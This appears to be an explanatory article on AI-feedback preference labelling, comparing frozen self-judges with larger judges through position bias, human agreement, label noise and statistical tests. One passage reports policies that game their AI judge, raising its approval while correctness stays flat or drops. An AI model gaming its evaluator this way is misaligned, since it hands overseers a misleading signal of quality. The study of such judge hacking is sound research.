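# Frozen Self-Judges and Larger Judges as Sources of AI Preference Labels

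## What is a frozen judge, and what makes a preference label reliable?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, called the policy, on another model's judgements instead of people's. The second model, called the judge, compares or scores the policy's answers, and training makes the policy more likely to write the kind of answers the judge rates highly. RLAIF grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare the answers. Much of its appeal is its lower cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a label costs about 6 US cents from a model and 67 cents from a person.

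A self-judge is the policy itself or an earlier checkpoint of it (a copy saved during training). A larger judge is a model with more parameters than the policy, from the same developer or a different one. Either kind is frozen if its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed while the policy trains. A frozen self-judge is easy to obtain and takes little compute to run, but it starts out with exactly the policy's abilities and so probably has its blind spots. A larger judge usually has more knowledge but needs more compute to evaluate each answer.

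### From two answers to a trained model

Suppose the task is to summarise Reddit posts, as in some of the experiments by Lee and colleagues. The policy receives a post and samples two summaries, with some randomness so that they differ. The judge receives the post, both summaries and an instruction about what makes a summary good, and it picks one. The recorded choice is a preference label, and thousands of these labels make up a training set.

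*Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) divides the standard pipeline into feedback collection, reward-model training and policy update. The second stage uses the labels to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a single answer and outputs a numerical score. It is trained to give higher scores to the answers the judge picked. In reinforcement learning, the policy then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that score high. Lee and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, since a policy without one can end up writing unnatural text that scores well.

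Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the judge picked, $y_l$ the one it rejected, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of the policy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how closely the policy must stay to the copy. The loss falls when training raises the picked answer's probability, relative to the fixed copy, more than the rejected answer's. The fixed copy is also frozen, but it isn't a judge because it doesn't label answers.

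With a reward model or basic DPO, the judge can finish labelling before the policy's training starts, whereas a live judge gives feedback throughout training. In what Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the weighted average $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$, rescaled to the range from −1 to 1, where $P(i)$ is the probability the judge gives to the score $i$. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked the judge whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct and computed the reward from the gap between its raw scores for "Yes" and "No". A live judge can also compare answers. In online AI feedback, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, the policy writes two answers at every training iteration and a model picks between them.

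A reward model usually learns from answers the policy generated at the start of training, so it becomes stale as the policy changes and its answers grow less like those early ones. A live judge avoids this problem because it never learned from the early answers. However, with no reward model in between, every training step rewards whatever the judge currently accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

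### Reading a label off the judge's probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lee and colleagues ended the judge's prompt with "Preferred Summary=" and used only the probabilities of "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to one. If the judge gives 0.24 to "1", 0.06 to "2" and the rest to other tokens, the rescaled probability for the first summary is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

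They then asked the judge again with the two summaries swapped, and averaged the two scores for each summary. If summary A gets 0.8 when the judge sees it first and 0.4 when the judge sees it second, its label is (0.8 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.6, and summary B's label is 0.4.

A and B are the same in both questions, so the drop from 0.8 to 0.4 comes from the order alone. This is position bias, where an answer's place in the prompt affects the judge's choice. Here it reverses the pick, from A with 0.8 when A is first to B with 0.6 when B is first.

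Lee and colleagues counted how often a judge picked the same position in both orders. The largest of three models in Google's PaLM 2 family did so on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21%, and the smallest on 56%. When the largest model stuck to one position, it was nearly always the first, while the two smaller ones nearly always stuck to the second. Averaging over both orders puts each answer in the favored position once, which removes most of the advantage, but it cannot recover a judgement that the model never made. If the smallest judge picks by position on more than half the pairs, its labels depend only weakly on the content of the answers.

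Averaging also hides whether the judge's pick changed with the order. A judge that gave A 0.6 in both orders would produce the same label as the judge in the example, whose pick flipped. A stricter rule is to discard any pair on which the two orders disagree, including the one in the example. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) reports training a small model this way, with 307 of 382 pairs passing and their labels used directly for DPO. The remaining labels are cleaner, but the rule presumably favours easy pairs, where one answer is plainly better.

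A label such as 0.6 is a soft label. Rounding it to 1 gives a hard label. The difference matters once a reward model trains on it, because for a label $p$ and scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ the training loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

With $p = 0.6$, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by about 0.4. With $p = 1$, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart even though the judge only slightly preferred A.

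### The feedback model in Constitutional AI

The method dates from *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They gave their judge, which they called the feedback model, a conversation, two possible replies and one of 16 principles drawn at random, such as a request to choose the less harmful reply. The judge answered a multiple-choice question with the replies as options (A) and (B), and the probabilities it assigned to them became the label.

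This judge was frozen and, in the terms used here, a close relative of the policy. It was a pretrained language model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained further as an assistant. The policy also started from a pretrained model, but was then trained on revised, less harmful answers. When Bai and colleagues wanted the judge to reason step by step before choosing, they switched to an assistant trained with human feedback to be helpful, because it wrote better reasoning. The judge was probably about as large as the policy, since the labels whose calibration they checked came from their 52-billion-parameter set-up, the size of their main policies.

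A fixed judge was convenient because it could label all the comparisons in one batch. It produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness. The rest of the pipeline was the same as for RLHF, so a laboratory that already trained on human labels only had to replace the source of one dataset. It could change the objective by rewriting the principles and running the judge again, without hiring more raters. Bai and colleagues suggested that future work could update the reward model with new AI feedback to keep it current with the policy's outputs.

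The practice continues at Anthropic in a changed form, with a judge from an earlier generation of the same model line as the policy. In January 2026 the company wrote that its Claude models use its current constitution to produce training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses."

### What "self or larger" leaves open

In practice, choosing between a self-judge and a larger judge involves four decisions, not just one about size. If an experiment changes several of them at once, researchers cannot tell which one mattered.

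Size is the judge's parameter count relative to the policy's. A family is a group of models from one developer line, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, that share data, architecture or ancestry. A larger judge from the policy's family may also share some of the policy's tendencies. A self-judge has the same size and family as the policy, while a larger judge can come from any family.

The judge can also be frozen or updated. Larger judges are normally frozen too, so freezing does not distinguish them from self-judges. A self-judge that isn't frozen changes with the policy, as in self-rewarding training, where each new version of the model takes over the judging. *AudioRSI* (2026) describes a related design for models that reason about sound. The critic is a copy of the policy's own weights, and each answer's reward depends on how it compares with the others in its group.

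Freezing can cover more than a model's weights. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, defines a judge as a model together with its prompt and the list of fields it must fill in. It froze all three before collecting any human labels, so the labels could not influence the judge they were meant to check. This also meant that any error in the prompt would remain to the end. Likewise, a judge that stays frozen during training applies the same standard throughout, even if that standard is wrong.

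The last decision is whether the judge labels a dataset once or gives feedback live during training. A large judge can be affordable if it runs once per pair, but might be too expensive if it runs on every answer throughout training.

| Set-up | Judge's size and family | Judge's weights | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, harmlessness | Probably same size, same family | Frozen | Labels made once |
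| Lee and colleagues, main runs | Larger, same family | Frozen | Labels made once |
| Lee and colleagues, same-size run | Same size, same family, different fine-tuning | Frozen | Labels made once |
| Lee and colleagues, direct-RLAIF on helpful dialogue | The policy's own starting checkpoint | Frozen | Live scores |
| Wang | Mostly larger, several families | Frozen | Live scores |
| *AudioRSI* | The policy itself | Change with the policy | Live comparisons |

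In the helpful-dialogue runs by Lee and colleagues, the larger judge labelled a dataset once, while the strict self-judge, the exact checkpoint from which the policy started, scored answers during training. Any difference between the two resulting policies could therefore come from the size of the judge or from the timing of its feedback. Wang kept the timing fixed and varied the judge's size and family, which makes the effect of size easier to isolate within a family. However, Wang's study covered only one kind of task and used policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters.

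### Three senses of reliability

Researchers call a judge reliable for at least three different reasons.

Human agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer that human raters picked. It suits tasks without a right answer, such as summarising or giving advice. Disagreement among raters limits how high the score can be expected to go. On the summary dataset that Lee and colleagues used, two raters agreed on only 73–77% of pairs. The measure also ignores the judge's confidence, so a label of 0.51 for the answer the raters picked counts as much as a label of 0.99.

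Correctness applies where somebody can check the answer, as in arithmetic. The most informative measure is often the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. In one of Wang's examples, a policy adding 5, 8 and 28 pictures laid out every step properly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times the policy's size accepted the solution with a score of 0.82.

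A judge is useful as a training signal if a policy trained on its feedback performs better, according to human evaluators or an answer key. This is the result developers want, and it is the most expensive to measure because it requires a full training run.

A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. Rounding soft labels to hard ones doesn't change the judge's picks, so it doesn't change their agreement with humans, but Bai and colleagues judged qualitatively that soft labels trained much better policies. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from the same judge, one using a plain prompt and the other a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The plain-prompt reward model matched human choices more often, 77.9% against 74.2%, but human evaluators preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed-prompt reward model 59% of the time. The raw labels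 from the detailed prompt had matched human choices more often than those from the plain prompt, so agreement with people also depends on whether it is measured before or after training the reward model.

A judge can also label answers fairly accurately and still fail to improve the policy trained on its labels. Before training, one of Wang's judges, a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, was given pairs of right and wrong maths answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and it scored the right one higher about 81% of the time. After 150 training steps against this judge, the share of the policy's test answers that it accepted had risen from 0.69 to 0.90, while the share that were right had gone from 0.61 to 0.59. The same recipe with true correctness as the reward raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, so the policy had room to improve. Self-judges can fail in the same way.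 In an experiment from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), one Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters served as both policy and judge. The judge's approval rose in three of five runs with no detectable change in the number of right answers.

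## How often does each kind of judge agree with human raters?

Lee and colleagues asked three PaLM 2 models, which differ mainly in size, to pick the better summary from pairs of Reddit summaries that human raters had already compared. The largest model, PaLM 2 L, matched the rater's choice on 78.0% of pairs, PaLM 2 S on 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS on 62.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

The policy in those experiments was a PaLM 2 XS model, so the smallest judge is close to a self-judge, although its fine-tuning was different. The largest judge, from the same family, agreed with people about 15 percentage points more often than the smallest. Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so sampling error is around 1.5 points either way, too small to change the ordering.

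The pairs were easier than average, though. Raters had scored each pair from 1 to 9, with scores near either end showing a strong preference, and Lee and colleagues kept only the pairs scored 1, 2, 8 or 9. A judge that labels training data also has to label close calls, where it presumably agrees with people less often.

### Position bias and the size gap

Part of the gap probably comes from position bias, which decided the pick on 56% of pairs for the smallest judge, PaLM 2 XS, and 18% for the largest, PaLM 2 L. As a rough estimate, if the averaged labels are no better than guesses on those pairs, guessing accounts for 28 points (half of 56) of PaLM 2 XS's 62.7% agreement with people. The other 34.7 points come from the 44% of pairs where its pick stayed the same when the order was swapped, so it agreed with people on about 79% of those. The same calculation gives 84% for PaLM 2 L, which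 shrinks the gap from 15 points to 5.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the averaged labels match people on 50% of the position-bound pairs. If they match on 55%, the two figures become 73% and 83%, so position bias might explain anywhere from a third to two thirds of the gap. A developer with only a small self-judge could drop every pair where the judge's preference changes with the order, but for a judge like PaLM 2 XS that would discard more than half the dataset.

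### Prompts and tasks

Agreement also depends on the prompt. When simply asked to choose the better summary, PaLM 2 L agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs. Giving it detailed instructions and asking it to reason before choosing raised this to 78.0%. Worked examples didn't help, and with detailed instructions and no reasoning, eight examples cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, below PaLM 2 S's rate in the size comparison. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging their verdicts also lowered agreement. Lee and colleagues seem to have tuned their prompts only on the largest model, which may have put the smaller judges at a disadvantage.

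Agreement was lower on dialogue. PaLM 2 L agreed with human raters on 67–69% of pairs when judging which reply was more helpful and 69–72% when judging which was less harmful, depending on the prompt. These pairs had not gone through the confidence filter, so harder pairs and noisier human labels may explain some of the drop.

The reward models that the team trained on human labels indicate how predictable the human choices were. On held-out pairs, they agreed with human raters 79.3% of the time for summaries, 76.0% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Without training on any of those labels, the AI judge came close to the reward models on summaries and matched them on harmlessness. On helpfulness it fell about 7 points short, so it missed something about the raters' preferences that a small model could learn from examples.

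### The limit set by human error

Human labels contain mistakes, so even a perfect judge would disagree with some of them. Suppose each pair has a better answer, a human rater finds it with probability $h$, the judge finds it with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the observed agreement is

$$ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

Take $h = 0.85$. Two people then agree on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of pairs, within the 73–77% range for the summary dataset. A perfect judge scores 85%. Solving for $a$ gives

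$$a = \frac{\text{agreement} - (1-h)}{2h-1}$$

and an observed agreement of 78% implies $a = 0.63/0.70 = 0.90$. On these assumptions PaLM 2 L is right more often than the raters are, which is how a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

Noise in the human labels also makes judges look more alike than they are. At $h = 0.85$, each point of difference in observed agreement corresponds to about 1.4 points of difference in accuracy, so the 15-point gap in agreement between the largest and smallest PaLM 2 judges would be a 22-point gap in accuracy.

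| Judge | Observed agreement | Implied accuracy if $h = 0.85$ | Implied accuracy if $h = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 90% | 81% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 84% | 76% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 68% | 64% |

The last column is included because 0.85 may be the wrong value. The 73–77% range describes the dataset, but Lee and colleagues tested their judges on the pairs about which raters felt most confident, where people probably make fewer mistakes. If raters are right 95% of the time on those pairs, PaLM 2 L's accuracy is 81%, well below theirs, and the claim that it beats human raters no longer holds. The three judges rank the same either way.

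Independence is also doubtful, because some pairs are hard for everyone and the same superficial features can mislead both people and models. Let $c$ be the covariance between the judge's errors and the rater's, which is positive when both tend to err on the same pairs. Observed agreement then rises by $2c$. With $h = 0.85$ and $c$ at only 0.02, the 78% implies an accuracy of 0.84 instead of 0.90. Raters can also share errors with one another, and $h$ is then lower than their agreement suggests.

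In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) compared the features that sway people and judges. They collected the preferences of 102 researchers on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, then ran four open judges of 27 to 70 billion parameters on those same pairs in both orders. They estimated how an answer's chance of winning changed when it scored one standard deviation higher than its rival on a given feature.

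Answers with more citations did 3.5 points worse with people and 12.8 points worse with Skywork-Critic, a 70-billion-parameter model trained for judging. If the number of citations has little to do with quality, people and the judge share a bias, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 strongly favoured longer answers, while people had no significant preference about length. A preference that only the judge has lowers its agreement with people without breaking the independence assumption.

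The formula has a more basic problem with questions of taste. Two raters may want different things from a summary without either being wrong. In such cases $a$ has no clear meaning, and the agreement rate only measures how typical the judge's preferences are.

### Judges and benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers many more judges but rarely isolates the effect of size. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ran 50 open-weight judges, from 360 million parameters to a few tens of billions, on eight sets of labelled pairs. The table gives the average score of all 50 judges, first with the answers in one order and then averaged over both orders. The last column gives the score of a simple classifier that uses only the answers' lengths.

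| Benchmark | One order | Both orders | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (easy pairs) | 69.0% | 81.5% | 77% |
| MT-Bench | 62.6% | 69.7% | 62% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.0% | 68.4% | 96% |
| Chatbot Arena | 56.6% | 61.6% | 59% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 56.4% | 60.8% | 51% |
| HH-RLHF | 55.1% | 58.2% | 49% |
| JudgeBench | 51.6% | 54.5% | 52% |
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 48.3% | 45.6% | 80% |

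Agreement depends greatly on which pairs the judges see. In the adversarial part of LLMBar, the answer that looks better is the worse one, and the average judge agrees with human raters less than half the time. Averaging over both orders of the answers raises agreement on every other set but lowers it on this one, because position bias had partly hidden a bias towards longer answers.

The sets also measure different things. JudgeBench pairs right and wrong answers to hard questions in areas such as maths, coding and reasoning, so a score of 54.5% mostly reflects trouble telling which answer is correct. RewardBench 2 mixes correctness with preference. HH-RLHF is a closer measure of agreement with human raters. The 50 judges averaged 58% on it, while PaLM 2 L scored about 70% on the dialogue pairs that Lee and colleagues drew from it. An average that includes very small models can't be fairly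 compared with the score of a single large one, but 58% is low enough that we shouldn't assume any recent model will do as a judge.

On MT-Bench, the average judge agreed with the human label more often than people agreed with each other (69.7% against 64.6%). Under the formula above, those rates imply an accuracy of 77% for the raters and 86% for the average judge. The 86% seems too high for a group that includes a 360-million-parameter model. A likely reason is that the judges and raters share some biases, since length alone predicts the human choice on 62% of these pairs.

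Mukherjee and Sitaram name the top judge on each benchmark but don't break the results down by size. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic, which was built for judging, came first on RewardBench 2 and the adversarial LLMBar pairs, ahead of general models several times its size. General models, mostly with 24 to 32 billion parameters, came first on the other six benchmarks.

*Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider range. On RewardBench 2, DeepSeek-V3.2, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, scored 92.1%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.1%. Seven existing open judges and reward models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored between 48.7% and 79.7%. The largest of the seven, at 16 billion, scored 56.0%, below all three of the 8-billion models. The gap was narrower on the PPE benchmark, where the two leading models scored 69.0% and 76.4% and the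 seven smaller ones scored 58% to 63%.

The leading models differ from the others in family, training and age as well as size, so these results can't isolate the effect of size, but they do show how much training can improve a judge of fixed size. Zhang and colleagues built their judges from a single 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A basic version, fine-tuned on 9,000 examples, scored 64.7% on RewardBench 2. A version with better-organised reasoning and reinforcement learning on a further 21,000 examples scored 77.5%. The gain of nearly 13 points is close to the full gap between PaLM 2 XS and PaLM 2 L, though that gap was measured on a different test.

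The judge's performance also depended on what it reasoned about. When Zhang and colleagues trained it to consider many criteria, it improved slightly on pairs decided by preference and got worse on pairs decided by correctness. Training it to work out the answer first had the opposite effect. A developer who wants a small model to judge might therefore do better to train a copy of the policy's checkpoint for the task than to use the checkpoint unchanged.

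A weak judge may also contain more information than its verdicts show. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the judges' internal activations without changing the judges. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the probe matched human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the verdicts. Much of that came from the probe learning that shorter answers tended to win, but agreement was still 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. Across the eight sets, a simpler probe raised the weakest quarter of judges from 50% to 65% and halved the gap between them and the strongest quarter. However, it needs human labels from the same kind of task, and it gained almost nothing on JudgeBench or HH-RLHF.

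A much stronger judge is usually available for a small policy, and it will usually agree with human raters more often than the policy's frozen self-judge does. A laboratory training one of the best models may have no stronger judge available, and its frozen self-judge could be as good as any other judge it can get.

### A task on which experts often disagree

Stronger models don't always agree well with people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

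Getting usable labels was hard. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

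Other researchers match the final labels an estimated 77% of the time. Often no single other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate comes from drawing one other researcher's score for each proposal and comparing the two. In the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, the match rate is 83%.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from chance and the order of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tasks at the time.

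When both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, models failed partly because they put too much weight on how directly each one did so, although the instructions told them not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. When the team removed the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these pairs. More reasoning also helped Fable 5, which went from 48% at low effort to 60% at the maximum. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved some models' probabilities by as much as 25 points.

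TASTE is an extreme case because it uses a task with no answer key. Even so, a developer who used any of these judges to train a policy to write better research proposals would get labels that are close to random.

### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Studies often find that judges differ by a few percentage points in how often they agree with human raters. A developer choosing between two judges can best test whether such a gap is real by running both on the same pairs and looking only at the pairs where exactly one judge matches the human label.

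Suppose judges A and B label 1,000 pairs. A alone is right on 140 and B alone on 100, with "right" meaning that the judge matches the human label. On the other 760 they are both right or both wrong, so those pairs can't help to separate them. A's agreement is 4 points higher than B's. If the judges were equally good, each of the 240 pairs would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the test statistic is

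$$z = \frac{140-100}{\sqrt{140+100}} \approx 2.58$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.01. This is McNemar's test. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 1 to 7 points.

An unpaired test wastes information because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples, ignoring that both judges rated the same easy and hard pairs. As a result, if A scored 78% and B 74%, it would give a p-value of about 0.04 on the same data. Mukherjee and Sitaram used the paired test to compare a 24-billion-parameter judge's verdicts with a probe on the same judge. The probe was 4.9 points better on 590 pairs, with a p-value of 0.005.

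TASTE is too small to show whether a gap like this is real. With 92 pairs and the same rates as in the example, A alone would be right on about 13 pairs and B alone on 9. A split at least that uneven would happen about half the time even if the two judges were equally accurate. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but one proposal in TASTE can appear in up to ten pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

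McNemar's test compares two judges with each other. To test whether a judge can stand in for a human rater, Calderon and colleagues proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025. It needs several people to label the same items. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, with a small allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it does so for at least half of the people. This avoids treating any one rater as correct, but the test is easier to pass when the raters agree less with one another. A judge that does little better than chance could pass on a task like the first round of TASTE scoring, where colleagues matched each other 53% of the time.

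## Do more accurate labels produce a better model?

Lee and colleagues trained one summarisation policy on labels from their largest judge and another on labels from their smallest, and the two performed almost equally well. Both policies started from the same PaLM 2 XS model, which had been trained on example summaries and also served as the baseline. Human evaluators preferred the first policy's summaries to the baseline's 71% of the time and the second policy's 68% of the time, although the larger judge had agreed with people about 15 percentage points more often.

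The gap between 71% and 68% has a p-value of 0.07, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 6 points. The larger judge may have helped a little. Length explains part of both win rates, because training made the summaries longer (164 characters on average with the larger judge's labels, against 132 for the baseline) and people tend to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues modelled how the evaluators' choices depended on relative length, then estimated the win rates at equal length.

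| Source of the reward | Win rate over baseline | Estimate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the larger judge (PaLM 2 L) | 71% | 59% |
| Labels from the same-size judge (PaLM 2 XS) | 68% | 59% |
| Live scores from the same-size judge | 74% | 65% |
| Human labels | 73% | 61% |

After a rough correction for length, the two judges' labels do equally well. The three-point gap between the judges would be weak evidence even without that correction. In a separate experiment, a policy trained with what appears to be the same recipe as the 71% one beat the baseline 67% of the time, a difference of four points.

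Checkpoint selection may also have improved the small judge's results. Lee and colleagues saved several checkpoints from each training run and chose the final one partly by having an off-the-shelf language model compare them with the baseline. If that model was large, it could have screened out checkpoints that the small judge's labels had damaged.

### Live scores from the small judge

The policy that PaLM 2 XS scored directly during training has the highest win rate in the table. Evaluators preferred its summaries to those of the policy trained on the same judge's labels 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for this: reward models go stale, and they lose information when they learn to imitate the judge. This judge's strong position bias could be another reason, since it can't arise when the judge sees one answer at a time.

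On helpful dialogue, the policy trained with live scoring from its own starting checkpoint beat the baseline 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the policy trained on the large judge's labels and 64% for the one trained on human labels. A frozen self-judge can therefore improve a policy, but the comparison with the large judge changes both the judge's size and the timing of its feedback. The experiments didn't include live scoring with the large judge, which might have done better still.

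### Why noisy labels can be enough

A reward model learns from patterns across thousands of labels, so it can pick up a preference that many individual labels get wrong. Suppose summaries that include the poster's actual question deserve to win 60% of the time against summaries that leave it out. If a judge mislabels each pair with probability $e$, whatever the pair contains, the share of wins it gives them is

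$$0.6(1-e) + 0.4e = 0.5 + 0.1(1-2e)$$

The errors multiply the lead over 50% by $1-2e$ but don't reverse it. If we treat agreement with humans as accuracy for now, the large judge has $e = 0.22$ and picks these summaries 55.6% of the time, while the small judge has $e = 0.373$ and picks them 52.5% of the time.

Random variation in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed to detect the lead grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$. For the lead to be two standard errors above zero, the large judge has to label about 320 pairs and the small one about 1,550. The ratio is

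$$\left(\frac{1-2(0.22)}{1-2(0.373)}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.56}{0.254}\right)^2 \approx 4.9$$

Mistakes by the human raters don't change this ratio. If the judge has accuracy $a$ and the rater has accuracy $h$, then under the earlier formula, twice the agreement rate minus one equals $(2a-1)(2h-1)$, and the rater's factor, $2h-1$, cancels in the ratio.

The summary dataset has about 92,000 pairs. By this calculation, labelling all of them with the small judge gives as much information as labelling 19,000 with the large one, which may well be enough for a small reward model. The reward models' accuracy fits this account. The model trained on the small judge's labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, compared with 62.7% for the labels themselves. For the large judge, the figures were 74.2% for the reward model and 78.0% for the labels. The labels and reward models were tested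 on different pairs, so these comparisons are approximate, but the gap was about 15 points between the two sets of labels and 8 between the reward models trained on them.

Soft labels probably narrow the gap too. When a judge picks by position, averaging over both orders can produce a label near 0.5, which mostly trains the reward model to score the two answers alike. If such pairs contribute nothing, the small judge provides 44 useful labels per hundred, at 79% agreement, and the large judge provides 82, at 84%, according to the rough estimates from the discussion of position bias. The large judge's advantage then falls from 4.9 times to about 2.6.

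Extra labels help only if their errors differ from those in the existing labels. A judge that labels the same pair again tends to repeat its mistake, so a developer with a noisy judge needs to label more pairs.

How much label accuracy matters also depends on the training method. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels, while DPO is highly sensitive to them. The small judge did well when its labels were used to train a reward model, so that result might not carry over to DPO.

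At some point more labels stop helping. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not significant.

### Errors that do not average out

The calculation assumes that a judge is equally likely to be wrong on every pair. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of pairs in which the worse answer is longer and more polished. If the second kind makes up a fifth of the data, the judge is right 78% of the time overall. But $1-2e$ is −0.4 on those pairs, so more labels train the reward model more strongly to score the longer, more polished answer higher, even though it is worse. A judge that is right on 70% of both kinds is less accurate overall, but most of its labels favor the better answer on both.

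This could explain a surprising result in Lee and colleagues' test of sensitivity to label accuracy. Their detailed prompt raised the large judge's agreement with people by only about 2 points, which would help about as much as 15% more labels if the errors were random. Yet evaluators preferred the policy trained on the resulting labels an estimated 55% of the time, even at equal length. That is a larger effect than one would expect, given how little difference the 15-point gap between the judges had made. The detailed prompt defines coherence, accuracy and coverage, so it may have removed a few consistent errors that had a disproportionate effect. But the result comes from only one pair of training runs, and the difference could be luck.

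The reward model's agreement with human choices also poorly predicted policy quality on the other tasks. On helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels matched human choices about 8 percentage points less often than the one trained on human labels, but evaluators found the policies trained with the two models about equally good. On harmless dialogue, the gap in agreement was about 2 points, but evaluators rated 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained using AI labels, against 76% from the one trained using human labels.

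A small judge can also make fewer consistent errors than a large one if it has been adapted to the task. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) compares four sources of feedback for the same policy, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from Meta's OPT family. In some cases, a task-specific OPT judge with 125 million parameters produced a better policy than OpenAI's GPT-4, which was given only a prompt. Size made less difference than one might expect, though the judges also differed in specialisation. The result supports adapting a small judge to the task more than it supports using a frozen checkpoint.

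### The choice of pairs

A judge can only label the answers it receives, and some pairs are much more useful than others. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when neither is very good. Its main experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion parameters. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced a large preference dataset for this model, which relied on strong models for the preferred answers. The experiment replaced those answers with ones from Qwen 2.5 3B, which is less than half the policy's size, and paired them with still weaker answers.

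DPO on the weak pairs gave an average benchmark score 0.4 points higher than DPO on the original Tülu 3 data. When the preferred answers came from Llama 3.2 3B, the policy gained 5.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The policy had started out better at these problems than that Llama model, so it wasn't simply copying better answers.

When a pair has one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model, the larger model's answer can be labeled as better without a judge. This label will sometimes be wrong, but it will be right most of the time if the gap between the models is wide enough. A weak self-judge should also be right most of the time when one answer is much better than the other, because it can probably tell a good answer from a bad one long before it can rank two good ones.

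In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pair choice more directly. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open models and scored them with one judge, a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters. They then built datasets by choosing pairs in different ways, and trained a policy, again the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and a separate reward model on each dataset. The table gives the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's score is its average across maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat, and the reward model's score is from RewardBench 2.

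| Pair of answers | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Both at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Two predicted to be strong | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Highest- and lowest-scored of all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
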